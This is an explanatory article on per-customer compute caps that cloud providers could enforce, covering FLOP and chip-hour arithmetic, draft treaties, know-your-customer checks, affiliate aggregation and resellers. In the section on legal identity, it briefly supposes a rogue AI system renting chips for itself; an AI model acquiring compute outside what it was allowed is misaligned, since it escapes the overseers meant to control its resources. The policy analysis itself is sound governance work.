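# Per-customer compute caps enforced by cloud providers

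## What a per-customer compute cap is

A per-customer compute cap is a limit on how much AI computing power one customer may rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells remote access to computers in its data centers. It combines a *capacity cap*, which limits how many AI chips the customer may hold at once, with a *cumulative cap*, which limits the total computation the customer may receive over a stated period, such as a year. The idea grew out of proposals to restrict the scale of AI training, and the most similar laws are US export controls on AI computing power.

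### How developers rent chips

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A big training run uses thousands of them together, and a data center that can house them is so expensive that many developers rent computing capacity instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes the usual arrangement, known as infrastructure as a service. The provider supplies the building, power, cooling, network and chips, and the customer connects remotely and runs its own software. Leading AI companies have also worked this way. When the paper was written, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google.

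The provider keeps control of the hardware. It can grant or revoke a customer's access to particular machines, and it records use for billing. A convenient unit for those records is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour, whether or not the customer uses it. A customer that holds 1,000 chips for a day has used 24,000 chip-hours.

Chip-hours compare badly across chip models, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one in the same hour. So a regulator also needs a unit of work and a unit of speed. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP in a training run is the standard measure of its size. For speed, US export controls use total processing performance, or TPP:

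TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bits in each input number)

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by the bit length adjusts for chips working faster on shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100, for instance, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and either figure gives a TPP of roughly 15,840. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses that number to define the H100-equivalent, the amount of any chip that matches the peak speed of one H100.

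Speed and work are linked by time, and by how well the software uses the chip:

total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which they consider realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, clusters of different sizes would take the following times to reach two thresholds in their draft.

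| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Every entry in the right-hand column works out to about 280,000 chip-hours, which is why a per-customer cap needs two numbers, one for capacity and one for cumulative use. With only a capacity cap, a customer can hold a modest cluster for years. A cumulative cap limits that, but on its own it lets a customer take a huge cluster for an afternoon and finish before anyone has looked at the account.

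### Renting what one may not own

One precursor to the per-customer cap is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). It would ban AI systems worldwide above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow regulations and safeguards. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. The parties would review the moratorium figure every year, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

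Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their draft agreement in November 2025. It keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP and adds a rule about hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, if the chips share a site or a fast network, would have to be kept in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. As the table shows, someone training in secret just below the limit would need about two years to reach the banned level. The ban itself would have a much larger effect, since by the paper's count between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

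Neither text limits compute per cloud customer. Miotti and Wasil cap the compute that goes into an AI system. Scher and colleagues cap the compute used in a training run and the size of an unmonitored cluster, but none of their fifteen articles limits how many chips one customer may rent inside a declared facility.

That leaves a gap in any regime that relies on chip concentration alone. Suppose a country forbids everyone to run more than 16 H100-equivalents, except for a few licensed operators that a regulator allows to run larger data centers. A start-up may not own 10,000 H100s, but if it can rent them from a licensed operator for a little over a day, it can still do 10^24 FLOP of training, and the ownership rule costs it only the rental fee. Consolidation makes such a deal easier to arrange, because it moves chips from small private clusters into large facilities that rent them out. Scher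 and colleagues expect that owners whose small clusters have to move into bigger data centers would keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Their draft fills the gap with inspectors, who would monitor what the chips in declared facilities are doing, using cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared workloads. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve in writing any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If all of this works, it matters little who rents the chips. The draft's closest thing to a rule on customers is a comment that companies from countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips inside it, and that members could ban this if they needed to.

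Inspectors have much less to check under a per-customer cap. The operator has to know who holds which chips and for how long, which it mostly knows from billing, but not what the chips are computing. However, the cap is less precise than a training threshold. A threshold applies to one run, so a company may do any number of smaller runs beneath it, while a cap counts everything the customer does, including harmless work and the everyday running of finished models. A cap could therefore supplement workload monitoring, or replace it where inspectors do not yet have the tools.

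Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests something close to a cumulative cap. A "governor" could license a user for a set amount of training or inference (running a finished model), measured in time, FLOP or tokens, after which the user would need new permission. Aguirre would build the meter into the chip, whereas a per-customer cap puts it in the provider's accounts. That makes the cap quicker to introduce, but only as trustworthy as the provider.

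### The provider as enforcer

Governments already make private companies do regulatory work of this sort. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records and stop suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could take on four such roles:

- *Securer*: protecting models, data and infrastructure against theft and attack.
- *Record keeper*: collecting and keeping high-level information on who uses how much compute.
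- *Verifier*: actively checking customers' identities, and checking that their activities match what they have declared.
- *Enforcer*: restricting or refusing compute when a customer breaks the rules.

A per-customer cap is a form of enforcement, since it takes effect when the provider refuses a request for more chips. It also depends on two of the other roles. The provider needs records to keep a running total to compare with the limit, and identity checks to prevent one customer from posing as several.

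Enforcing a cap is relatively easy. Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement, meaning the withdrawal of service from a particular customer, as "highly feasible" and already widely used. They say that providers cannot today enforce restrictions against a particular AI model without looking at the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives account-level enforcement the same rating and lists limits on accelerator allocation among the available measures. It also says the main weaknesses are that customers can move to providers in laxer jurisdictions and that account-level enforcement does not cover chips a company keeps on its own premises.

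Providers also routinely set numerical limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents the quotas that Amazon, Google and OpenAI publish for their AI services, such as requests or tokens per minute, and treats them as a possible tool for regulators. These quotas mostly govern the use of finished models, and providers raise them for more valuable customers, so an enterprise account gets more than a free one. A regulatory cap would use similar systems but go against the provider's commercial interest, because the provider would have to turn away its largest buyers.

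That reversal is one reason to be careful about handing over the enforcer's role. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies civilian control over military AI, warns that a provider acting as record keeper can become the sole source of facts that the state cannot verify. The warning also applies to caps, where the company that counts the chip-hours earns money on each one.

### Refusing compute and reporting it

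Laws and proposals attach several easily confused consequences to reaching a set amount of compute. A cap prevents the customer from using more, while a reporting threshold lets the customer continue but requires someone to tell the government.

The best-known reporting threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold for the ban in the two draft treaties. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer who crossed it, but the customer would have kept access to the chips. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from all four of the provider's roles. A provider can report without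 enforcing anything, and it can refuse compute without telling a regulator.

An approval gate falls between the two. The provider or regulator withholds compute until the customer has met some condition. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that withholds compute for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the article's text makes the middle band a gate too, but a comment further down describes the band as "reporting but not approval", so the drafting is unsettled on this point. A per-customer cap can work as a gate if the regulator is willing to raise the limit for customers who apply. It is still a cap because, by default, the customer gets no more chips.

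Defaults matter because customers can use compute as quickly as the table shows. A customer with 10,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, so a report filed at the end of the month would come after the model had been trained.

### Hard limits or targeted ones

Some people who want to govern AI through cloud providers do not want general caps. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) advised the US Commerce Department on whether to restrict Chinese access to rented chips. It recommended identity checks for customers above a high compute threshold, similar to those proposed two months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It opposed a blanket ban on countries, arguing that this would shrink the American share of the market, push China to build its own capacity,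 and send customers to less regulated states. Rented compute also has an advantage over exported chips because the provider can switch it off later. The government could therefore wait, watch who was using a lot of compute, and tighten the rules once a serious risk appeared.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) argues against waiting for evidence of danger, and chiefly against voluntary company policies that let developers keep scaling up until tests show that a model is dangerous. Miotti argues that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe before proceeding. The policies also depend on reliable tests, which do not yet exist, and with a risk of extinction there may be no chance to correct a late response. Miotti therefore wants a fixed limit for every developer outside a single international institute,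 beginning with a national cap in one major country. Miotti expects little disruption because the vast majority of AI work in 2023 used far less than 10^24 FLOP.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, partly because Heim and Egan were writing about export controls and Chinese access, while Miotti was writing about human extinction. Heim and Egan also wanted a hard per-customer cap for a small group of customers. They recommended that American providers be unable to supply above-threshold compute to organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties under trade restrictions.

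People still disagree about how the rules should treat a customer about whom the government knows nothing in particular. Heim and Egan would let that customer buy, under observation. This seems right if danger builds up slowly enough for officials to see it and act, and their case rested partly on the judgment that the models of 2023 had not yet shown significant national security risks. A general cap makes more sense if one large run by an unlisted company could do the damage, because a list stops only the buyers already on it. The drawback is that every large customer would have to stay under the limit or apply for an exception. The incentive to rent abroad, which worried Heim and Egan in the case of one country, would also extend to all of them.

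## Setting the two limits

A regulator who wants a general cap is likely to start with an aim such as "no training run above X FLOP". A cloud provider cannot apply that directly, because it rents out chips by the hour and does not see training runs. Someone has to convert X into a limit on chips and a limit on chip-hours. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on assumptions about how customers use the chips, and people disagree widely about what X should be.

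### From FLOP to chips and hours

The conversion uses the formula given earlier, compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time. Heim and Egan applied it to the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, assuming a 60-day run on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second at peak, so at 40 percent utilization it does about 2.05 × 10^21 in 60 days. Dividing 10^26 by that gives roughly 48,700 chips. Heim and Egan put the minimum at 48,000.

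Running for 1,440 hours each, those chips use about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $350 million at the $5 per chip-hour Heim and Egan assumed. The total does not depend on the choice of 60 days, since half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time. X therefore fixes the number of chip-hours, but the regulator must also choose a length of time to derive a number of chips from it.

The formula can also convert a customer's bill into an amount of compute. A customer that held 10,000 H100s for 30 days received 7.2 million chip-hours, which is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or about 10^25 at 40 percent utilization. The provider knows the peak figure but can only guess how much compute the customer actually used. Heim and Egan point out that billing records give the maximum FLOP available to a customer, who may have spread it over many separate jobs.

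The regulator therefore has to decide what utilization to assume. Suppose X is 10^25. If the regulator assumes 40 percent, each customer gets 7.0 million chip-hours, and a customer with better software that reaches 50 percent can do 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter over the limit. If the regulator counts every hour at full peak speed, the allowance falls to 2.81 million chip-hours and no customer using 16-bit arithmetic can exceed X, but ordinary customers can then do much less computation than X.

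### An example customer

Suppose a regulator lets a customer hold at most 4,000 H100s at any moment and receive at most 10^25 FLOP in any 365 days. If the provider counts each chip-hour as if the chip ran at its peak 16-bit speed, one H100-hour uses 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP of the allowance.

| Example customer | |
|---|---|
| Capacity cap | 4,000 H100s |
| Cumulative cap | 10^25 FLOP in any 365 days |
| The same in chip-hours | about 2.81 million |
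| Time to use it up at full capacity | 29 days |
| Chips it would keep busy all year | about 320 |
| FLOP actually done at 40% utilization | 4 × 10^24 |

The capacity cap is the chip-hour allowance divided by the shortest time in which the regulator will let a customer use it up. A regulator who wanted that time to be 90 days instead of 29 would set the cap at about 1,300 chips.

Without the cumulative cap, this customer could run 4,000 chips around the clock. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in 73 days and 10^26 in two years, so the capacity cap would only delay the run. Developers have already been lengthening their runs, to which the research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

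Long runs do have a drawback, because their methods go out of date. Suppose that algorithms improve by a factor of g each year and that a run has to keep the methods it began with. A run of T years that must end on a given date then starts with methods g^T times worse than those available when it ends. Its value is proportional to T ÷ g^T, which is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln(g). If g is 3, the best length is about 11 months, and a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

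I would not want a regulator to rely on this, though.

The restraint weakens if a government also restricts research on algorithms, since slower progress makes long runs worthwhile again. At g = 1.2, the best length is five and a half years. Developers can also keep training an existing model with newer methods. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov says OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this already.

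If the cumulative cap were the only limit, the customer could use 100,000 H100s at once and exhaust the year's allowance in 28 hours. Data centers that large exist. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center at the time could do that many in a month. A customer using the whole site could therefore finish one run in about a day and a half, if its software worked efficiently across so many chips.

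The capacity cap would leave the total at 10^25 FLOP, but it helps when the cumulative cap fails. If a provider has miscounted, or has given one company two allowances under different names, the capacity cap slows the customer enough to leave weeks to notice the problem.

### Choosing the unit

The example uses H100s for capacity and FLOP for the total. A regulator could write the same limits in other units, which differ in how easily providers can meter them and how long they remain useful.

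| Unit | Metering | Fairness between chip types | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Easiest: an inventory | Poor: a slow chip counts as much as a fast one | Loosens as chips get faster |
| TPP | Chip count and a list of official speeds | Good for peak arithmetic speed | Keeps up with faster chips |
| Chip-hours | Easy: already on the bill | Poor, as with chip count | Loosens as chips get faster |
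| FLOP at peak speed | Chip-hours and a list of speeds | Good, if the rule names a bit length | Keeps up with faster chips |

Chip-hours are easy to meter partly because customers do not usually share an accelerator, as Heim and Egan note, so the provider can count each whole chip toward one account. FLOP actually performed would be the fairest unit for training, but the provider would need readings from the customer's workload to count them. The provider can avoid this by assuming that each chip runs at peak speed. It then needs only a table for converting chip-hours to FLOP, which the regulator has to extend whenever a new chip comes out.

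Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed, so it suits a capacity cap. The US export rule of November 2026 uses it to set a threshold of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A cumulative cap would have to multiply TPP by hours.

None of these units captures every difference between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a chip's performance at inference can improve much more than its peak speed suggests. A company that serves a finished model on the newest chips may therefore answer many more users under the same cap than a competitor using old chips.

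The bit length causes a larger problem. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a customer that can train its model in 8-bit without losing quality gets about twice the operations from each chip-hour. The example customer would then do 8 × 10^24 FLOP a year at 40 percent utilization, with no change in the ledger. Peak speed is therefore an upper bound only if the rule uses the chip's speed in the fastest arithmetic that people train with. Counting the example customer's chip-hours at 8-bit speed would halve its allowance to 1.4 million chip-hours.

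For older chips, a regulator could correct for this with a factor of two, but Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. On Rubins, the example customer could do about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 40 percent utilization, well above its nominal limit, without breaking any rule.

TPP handles this case better, because it multiplies speed by bit length and takes the highest result. That rates a Rubin at 2.2 times what its 16-bit speed alone would give. The H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* has the same effect, since it compares chips by their 8-bit speed. If a regulator counted H100-equivalents at 8 bits instead of 16, a customer could hold fewer than half as many Rubins, so the rule has to specify which bit length to use.

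### Comparison with current training runs

The example limits are low by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train, according to a New York Times graphic reported in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). The example customer would need 250 years of allowances to perform that many operations. Even with no cumulative cap, its 4,000 H100s would take 20 years.

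Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates of this kind can be off by a factor of 30, and notes that no developer of a leading model has published its own figure. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were 30 times too high, the true figure would still be about eight times what the example customer can do in a year.

Some frontier models need much less. According to backslashN, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later training stages. Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released that year, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov also complained that Anthropic had not said which kind of FLOP it counted, so the uncertainty about bit length affects this evidence as well as the rule. Even so, 10^26 FLOP is only 25 times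 the example customer's yearly output.

### Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

A limit set in FLOP stays equally strict as chips get faster, but it becomes looser as training methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a customer limited to C FLOP can train a model that would take C × g^t FLOP with today's methods.

Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic gained in 2026 cut the compute needed to train a given model by about a factor of three. If that is right and Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26. Three more years of threefold gains would reduce that to about 4 × 10^24, which the example customer can do in 29 days. Nobody knows whether gains of that size will continue, but if they do, a cap that looks very strict in its first year could permit a Fable-level model in its fourth.

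Meanwhile, the same cap would become stricter relative to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued and some developers were exempt from the cap, capped customers would fall further behind them every year, even as their own models improved. A regulator worried about absolute capability would have reason to lower the cap, while customers would ask for a higher one.

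To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. With g at 3, the example customer's cap of 2.81 million chip-hours would shrink to about 940,000 after one year and 310,000 after two. That would be hard on companies that had planned around the original cap. The regulator would also need a good estimate of g. Ritchie argues that outsiders cannot tell how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from know-how, because companies do not publish their training compute. Some regulators do receive those figures, so they may be able to estimate g better.

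The draft by Scher and colleagues would try to slow improvements in AI algorithms by restricting research on them. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A cloud provider cannot make that check by counting chip-hours, so a per-customer cap would need a separate authority to do it.

Another approach is to limit what the models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because they lower the loss too. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent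 research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A cloud provider also cannot measure the loss of a model it cannot see. A compute cap at least covers both stages, since the provider charges for the chips whatever the customer is training.

### How low the limit should be

Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and one reader publicly objected that this was far too low. The largest training runs then took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would need about 1,980 years to do that much. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no reason to forbid slow attempts to match them. The reader arrived at a limit of 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match those runs with algorithms ten times better.

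The draft's defenders replied that the agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than the reader's figure, and that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. Together, these changes cut the estimate from 1,980 years to about two.

The dispute is about the starting level, not the arithmetic. The reader took the largest existing models as the level to keep out of reach, reasoning that they had done no great harm. Scher and colleagues start from a much lower level, which makes sense if the agreement has to last for decades and restrictions on research won't stop all of it. The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms looks too small for a 50-year plan, because at threefold gains a year developers would use it up in about two years.

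Anthropic's disclosure weakens the objection further. If a frontier model can be trained with 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, then 64 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could train one in about 50 years with present methods, leaving no allowance for better algorithms. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers had assumed. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

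The same disagreement applies to a per-customer cap, although a provider can cut off a customer more easily than a government can find a hidden cluster. By the standard of Scher and colleagues, the example customer's limit is about ten times too high, because 280,000 chip-hours are enough for 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. If the cap only needs to keep the objector's 5 × 10^26 FLOP out of reach, the example customer's limit could be almost 50 times higher.

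## Deciding who counts as one customer

Both limits depend on each company getting only one allowance. If a provider applied the example customer's limits to accounts instead of companies, a developer with fifty accounts could hold 200,000 H100s and receive 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, about as much as the largest training runs of 2025 used. Forming another company to hold another account costs almost nothing compared with the rent for using up one allowance, which is about $14 million at $5 per chip-hour.

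The provider therefore has to find out who is behind each account and then decide which of those companies to count as one customer. Banks have long done the first job, which they call know-your-customer (KYC).

### What providers could borrow from banks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud providers to identify any customer whose total use reaches a threshold, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4. Providers would keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. They would also track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

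Most of this comes from US law against money laundering. Banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim also draw warnings from banking. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Reports then rose sharply, but customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split large transactions into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

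Complying with these laws cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for compute should be much cheaper, because few customers rent at this scale. Those who do usually negotiate with a sales team, which already wants to know who will pay.

A cap requires identity checks at much lower usage than a reporting scheme does. Egan and Heim can ignore small customers because they are not training frontier models, but under a cap a small account may be one of many held by the same company. If the provider checks identity only when an account reaches half the cap, a company can open any number of accounts and stop each one at 49 percent. If checks start at 1 percent instead, which is 40 chips or 28,000 chip-hours for the example customer, a company would need about 100 unidentified accounts to gain one extra allowance. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered scheme that would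 suit a cap, with light checks for everyone and full checks above a threshold.

### From the company name to the owner

The provider starts with legal identity. Egan and Heim's checklist includes proof of incorporation, a registered address, a list of directors and a tax number. The provider compares these with government registries. Egan and Heim add that requiring a real legal entity would help keep a rogue AI system from renting chips for itself.

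A shell company can pass this check because it is a registered company. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024) describes an appliance maker in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million. A broker had the buyer set up a company in Malaysia, with its own website and email addresses, to hide the Chinese parent. This was a purchase, but a similar company could also open a cloud account and rent the same number of chips without exceeding the example customer's capacity cap.

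The next step is to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control or who owns or controls at least 25 percent. If five founders hold 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership test. Someone who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer also falls short, with 24 percent, if the provider multiplies the two, even though that person may decide how the holding company votes its whole 40 percent. The control test can cover such cases, but applying it takes judgment.

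Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement that companies report their beneficial owners, due to start in 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers cannot rely on the requirement for domestic customers.

Beneficial owners are individuals, and a subsidiary of a large listed company may have none who owns more than 25 percent. So the provider also needs to know the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. The ultimate parent also matters under the US export rule of November 2026. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two companies changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent.

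If two supposedly unrelated customers have the same managers or pay from the same bank account, they may be linked in a way that share registers do not show. Neither sign proves much alone. Investors and lawyers, for example, often sit on several boards. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source of funds as a warning sign, and a customer who could not explain it might lose access.

Heim and colleagues find that customers can fake much of the information providers collect about them, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long. A provider's compute ledger, its running record of chip-hours, may therefore list an accurate total under a false name. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate the few very large customers using "enhanced due diligence", a practice from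 finance that can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners.

The provider also has to repeat the checks because companies change hands. When a parent buys a company, the provider can add that company's past use to the group's ledger. Sales are harder to handle, because if a departing subsidiary starts with an empty ledger, a developer could spin off its research team whenever it reached its cap. Copying the group's past use to the new company's ledger would prevent that, but it would be harsh on a subsidiary that had used very little.

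### The US identification rules

The US government has tried to require some of these checks since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. The verification effort stalled when the industry objected.

The department published a proposal in January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), its main requirements were that providers collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and try to identify the beneficial owners of each account. Providers would also report large training runs, as Executive Order 14110 called for, and the government could order them to close an account. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on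 customers' word for some training details.

The department had planned to finish the rules in 2024 but had not done so when President Trump revoked that order. The identity checks did not depend on the revoked order because they came from the 2021 order.

Even if the rule had been finished, it would not have been enough for a general cap, because it covered only foreign customers. An American company with fifty domestic accounts would have been outside it. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the checks to domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute.

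### Which companies to add together

Once the provider knows who owns its customers, it needs a rule for combining them. Any rule will sometimes combine companies that are really separate and miss others that are working together.

| Reason to combine | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Two start-ups with the same passive investor | A company that its real owner holds through a nominee |
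| Common control | Subsidiaries that have nothing to do with each other's work | Independent companies that train a model together |
| Common headquarters | Unrelated tenants of one building, or all firms from one country | A subsidiary abroad |
| Joint project | Companies that contribute to the same open-source software | Partners who hide their collaboration |
| Funding ties | Competitors with the same large backer | Affiliates that pay from their own revenue |

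Common control is probably the best default. A company usually has only one ultimate controller, so the provider can count each chip-hour toward one group's cap. Under a 25 percent ownership test, a company can have four qualifying owners and belong to four groups. If the provider then merges groups that share a member, rivals can end up counted as one customer.

Funding ties would cause even more trouble. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Nvidia has risked more than $170 billion on neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing capacity. A rule that combined companies with the same backer could treat many competing neoclouds as one customer. But a developer might pay an apparently independent company to rent chips for it, so shared funding is still a good reason to investigate.

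A headquarters rule makes more sense when the policy is about a country. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms under new contracts. That limit applies to all of a provider's Chinese customers combined, even if they are unrelated, so it would not stop a single developer from taking the whole 49 percent.

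The control test has a serious gap of its own, because one company could train a model until its allowance ran out, then hand it to an independent partner to continue with a fresh allowance. US limits on bank lending address a similar problem by adding together loans to separate borrowers when one borrows for the other's direct benefit. A cap could add together customers' chip use in the same way. But the provider cannot see who benefits, so it would have to ask customers to declare joint projects, with penalties for false declarations.

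### An example with three affiliates

Suppose the example customer is a parent company that rents no chips itself. It owns all of affiliate A, 60 percent of B and 30 percent of C, and it appoints three of C's five directors. A and B share the parent's headquarters, while C is in another country. Each affiliate asks the same provider for 2,000 H100s.

| Provider's rule | Counted as one customer | Chips granted | Total yearly allowance |
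|---|---|---|---|
| Every account is separate | None | 6,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Same headquarters, or ownership above 50% | A and B | 6,000 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ownership of at least 25%, or control | A, B and C | 4,000 | 10^25 FLOP |

If the provider counts every account as a separate customer, the three can run for 59 days before their allowances run out. At 40 percent utilization, they would do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, three times what the example customer should be able to do in a year.

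Combining only A and B does not reduce the number of chips, because their requests add up to exactly 4,000. But they then share an allowance, which they use up in 29 days, while C continues for another month.

Under the control test, the provider has to refuse 2,000 chips. If it serves whoever asks first, A and B may take all 4,000 of the others, even if the parent would rather give them to C. Letting the parent divide the 4,000 would be simpler, but C's other shareholders, who own 70 percent of the company, could fairly complain that they were losing chips because of the parent's other businesses. They might persuade the parent to give up its board seats so that C could have its own limit. The provider would then have to check that the parent had really given up control, for instance by looking at who pays C's bills.

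### Resellers and brokers

Some customers rent chips to rent them out again. *The Race to Rent Out Nvidia Chips in the Cloud Intensifies* (Palazzolo, Ma and colleagues) reports that Together AI, a San Francisco company, leased Nvidia servers from cloud providers and rented them to its own customers. If a provider counts a reseller as one customer, all of the reseller's clients have to share one allowance of 4,000 chips. If the provider exempts resellers, a developer can get one allowance directly and another through each reseller.

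A better rule would count each chip-hour toward the cap of the company that ultimately uses the chip. Any hours for which a reseller could not identify the user would count toward the reseller's own cap, which would give it a reason to check. Under Egan and Heim's checklist, providers would, where relevant, look into companies that sublet compute, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also covered resellers.

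The final user in a chain of rentals can also be one of the cloud provider's own customers. Gardizy and Holmes report that around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, Nvidia proposed to lease servers inside cloud providers' data centers and rent them to AI developers. Some of those developers were already among the world's biggest cloud customers. Under this arrangement, a provider's records could list Nvidia as the renter of chips that one of the provider's own large customers was using.

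A broker may arrange access to chips without renting any itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Aivres, a US company that does not publicly disclose its ownership, sold the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison 32 server racks holding 2,304 Nvidia chips for about $100 million. Aivres had reportedly found Indosat a client for the chips before the purchase. An introduction like this would not appear on a compute bill, so the cloud provider should record who brought in each customer. If one broker introduces several new companies that each rent just under the cap, the provider should check whether they have a common owner.

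### Model services, universities and the operator's own lab

A company that rents chips and sells access to its models should count as the customer, because it decides what the chips run, while its users only send requests. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of a compute provider, which can include a service that gives customers enough freedom to run their own workloads but excludes one that offers ready-made models. If the company also lets clients run their own training code, it is reselling the chips they use.

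This rule would restrict popular services. The example customer's allowance is only enough to run about 320 chips all year, and serving ordinary users could easily use all of it. A regulator could add a separate allowance for running finished models, but the provider would then need a way to tell that work from training.

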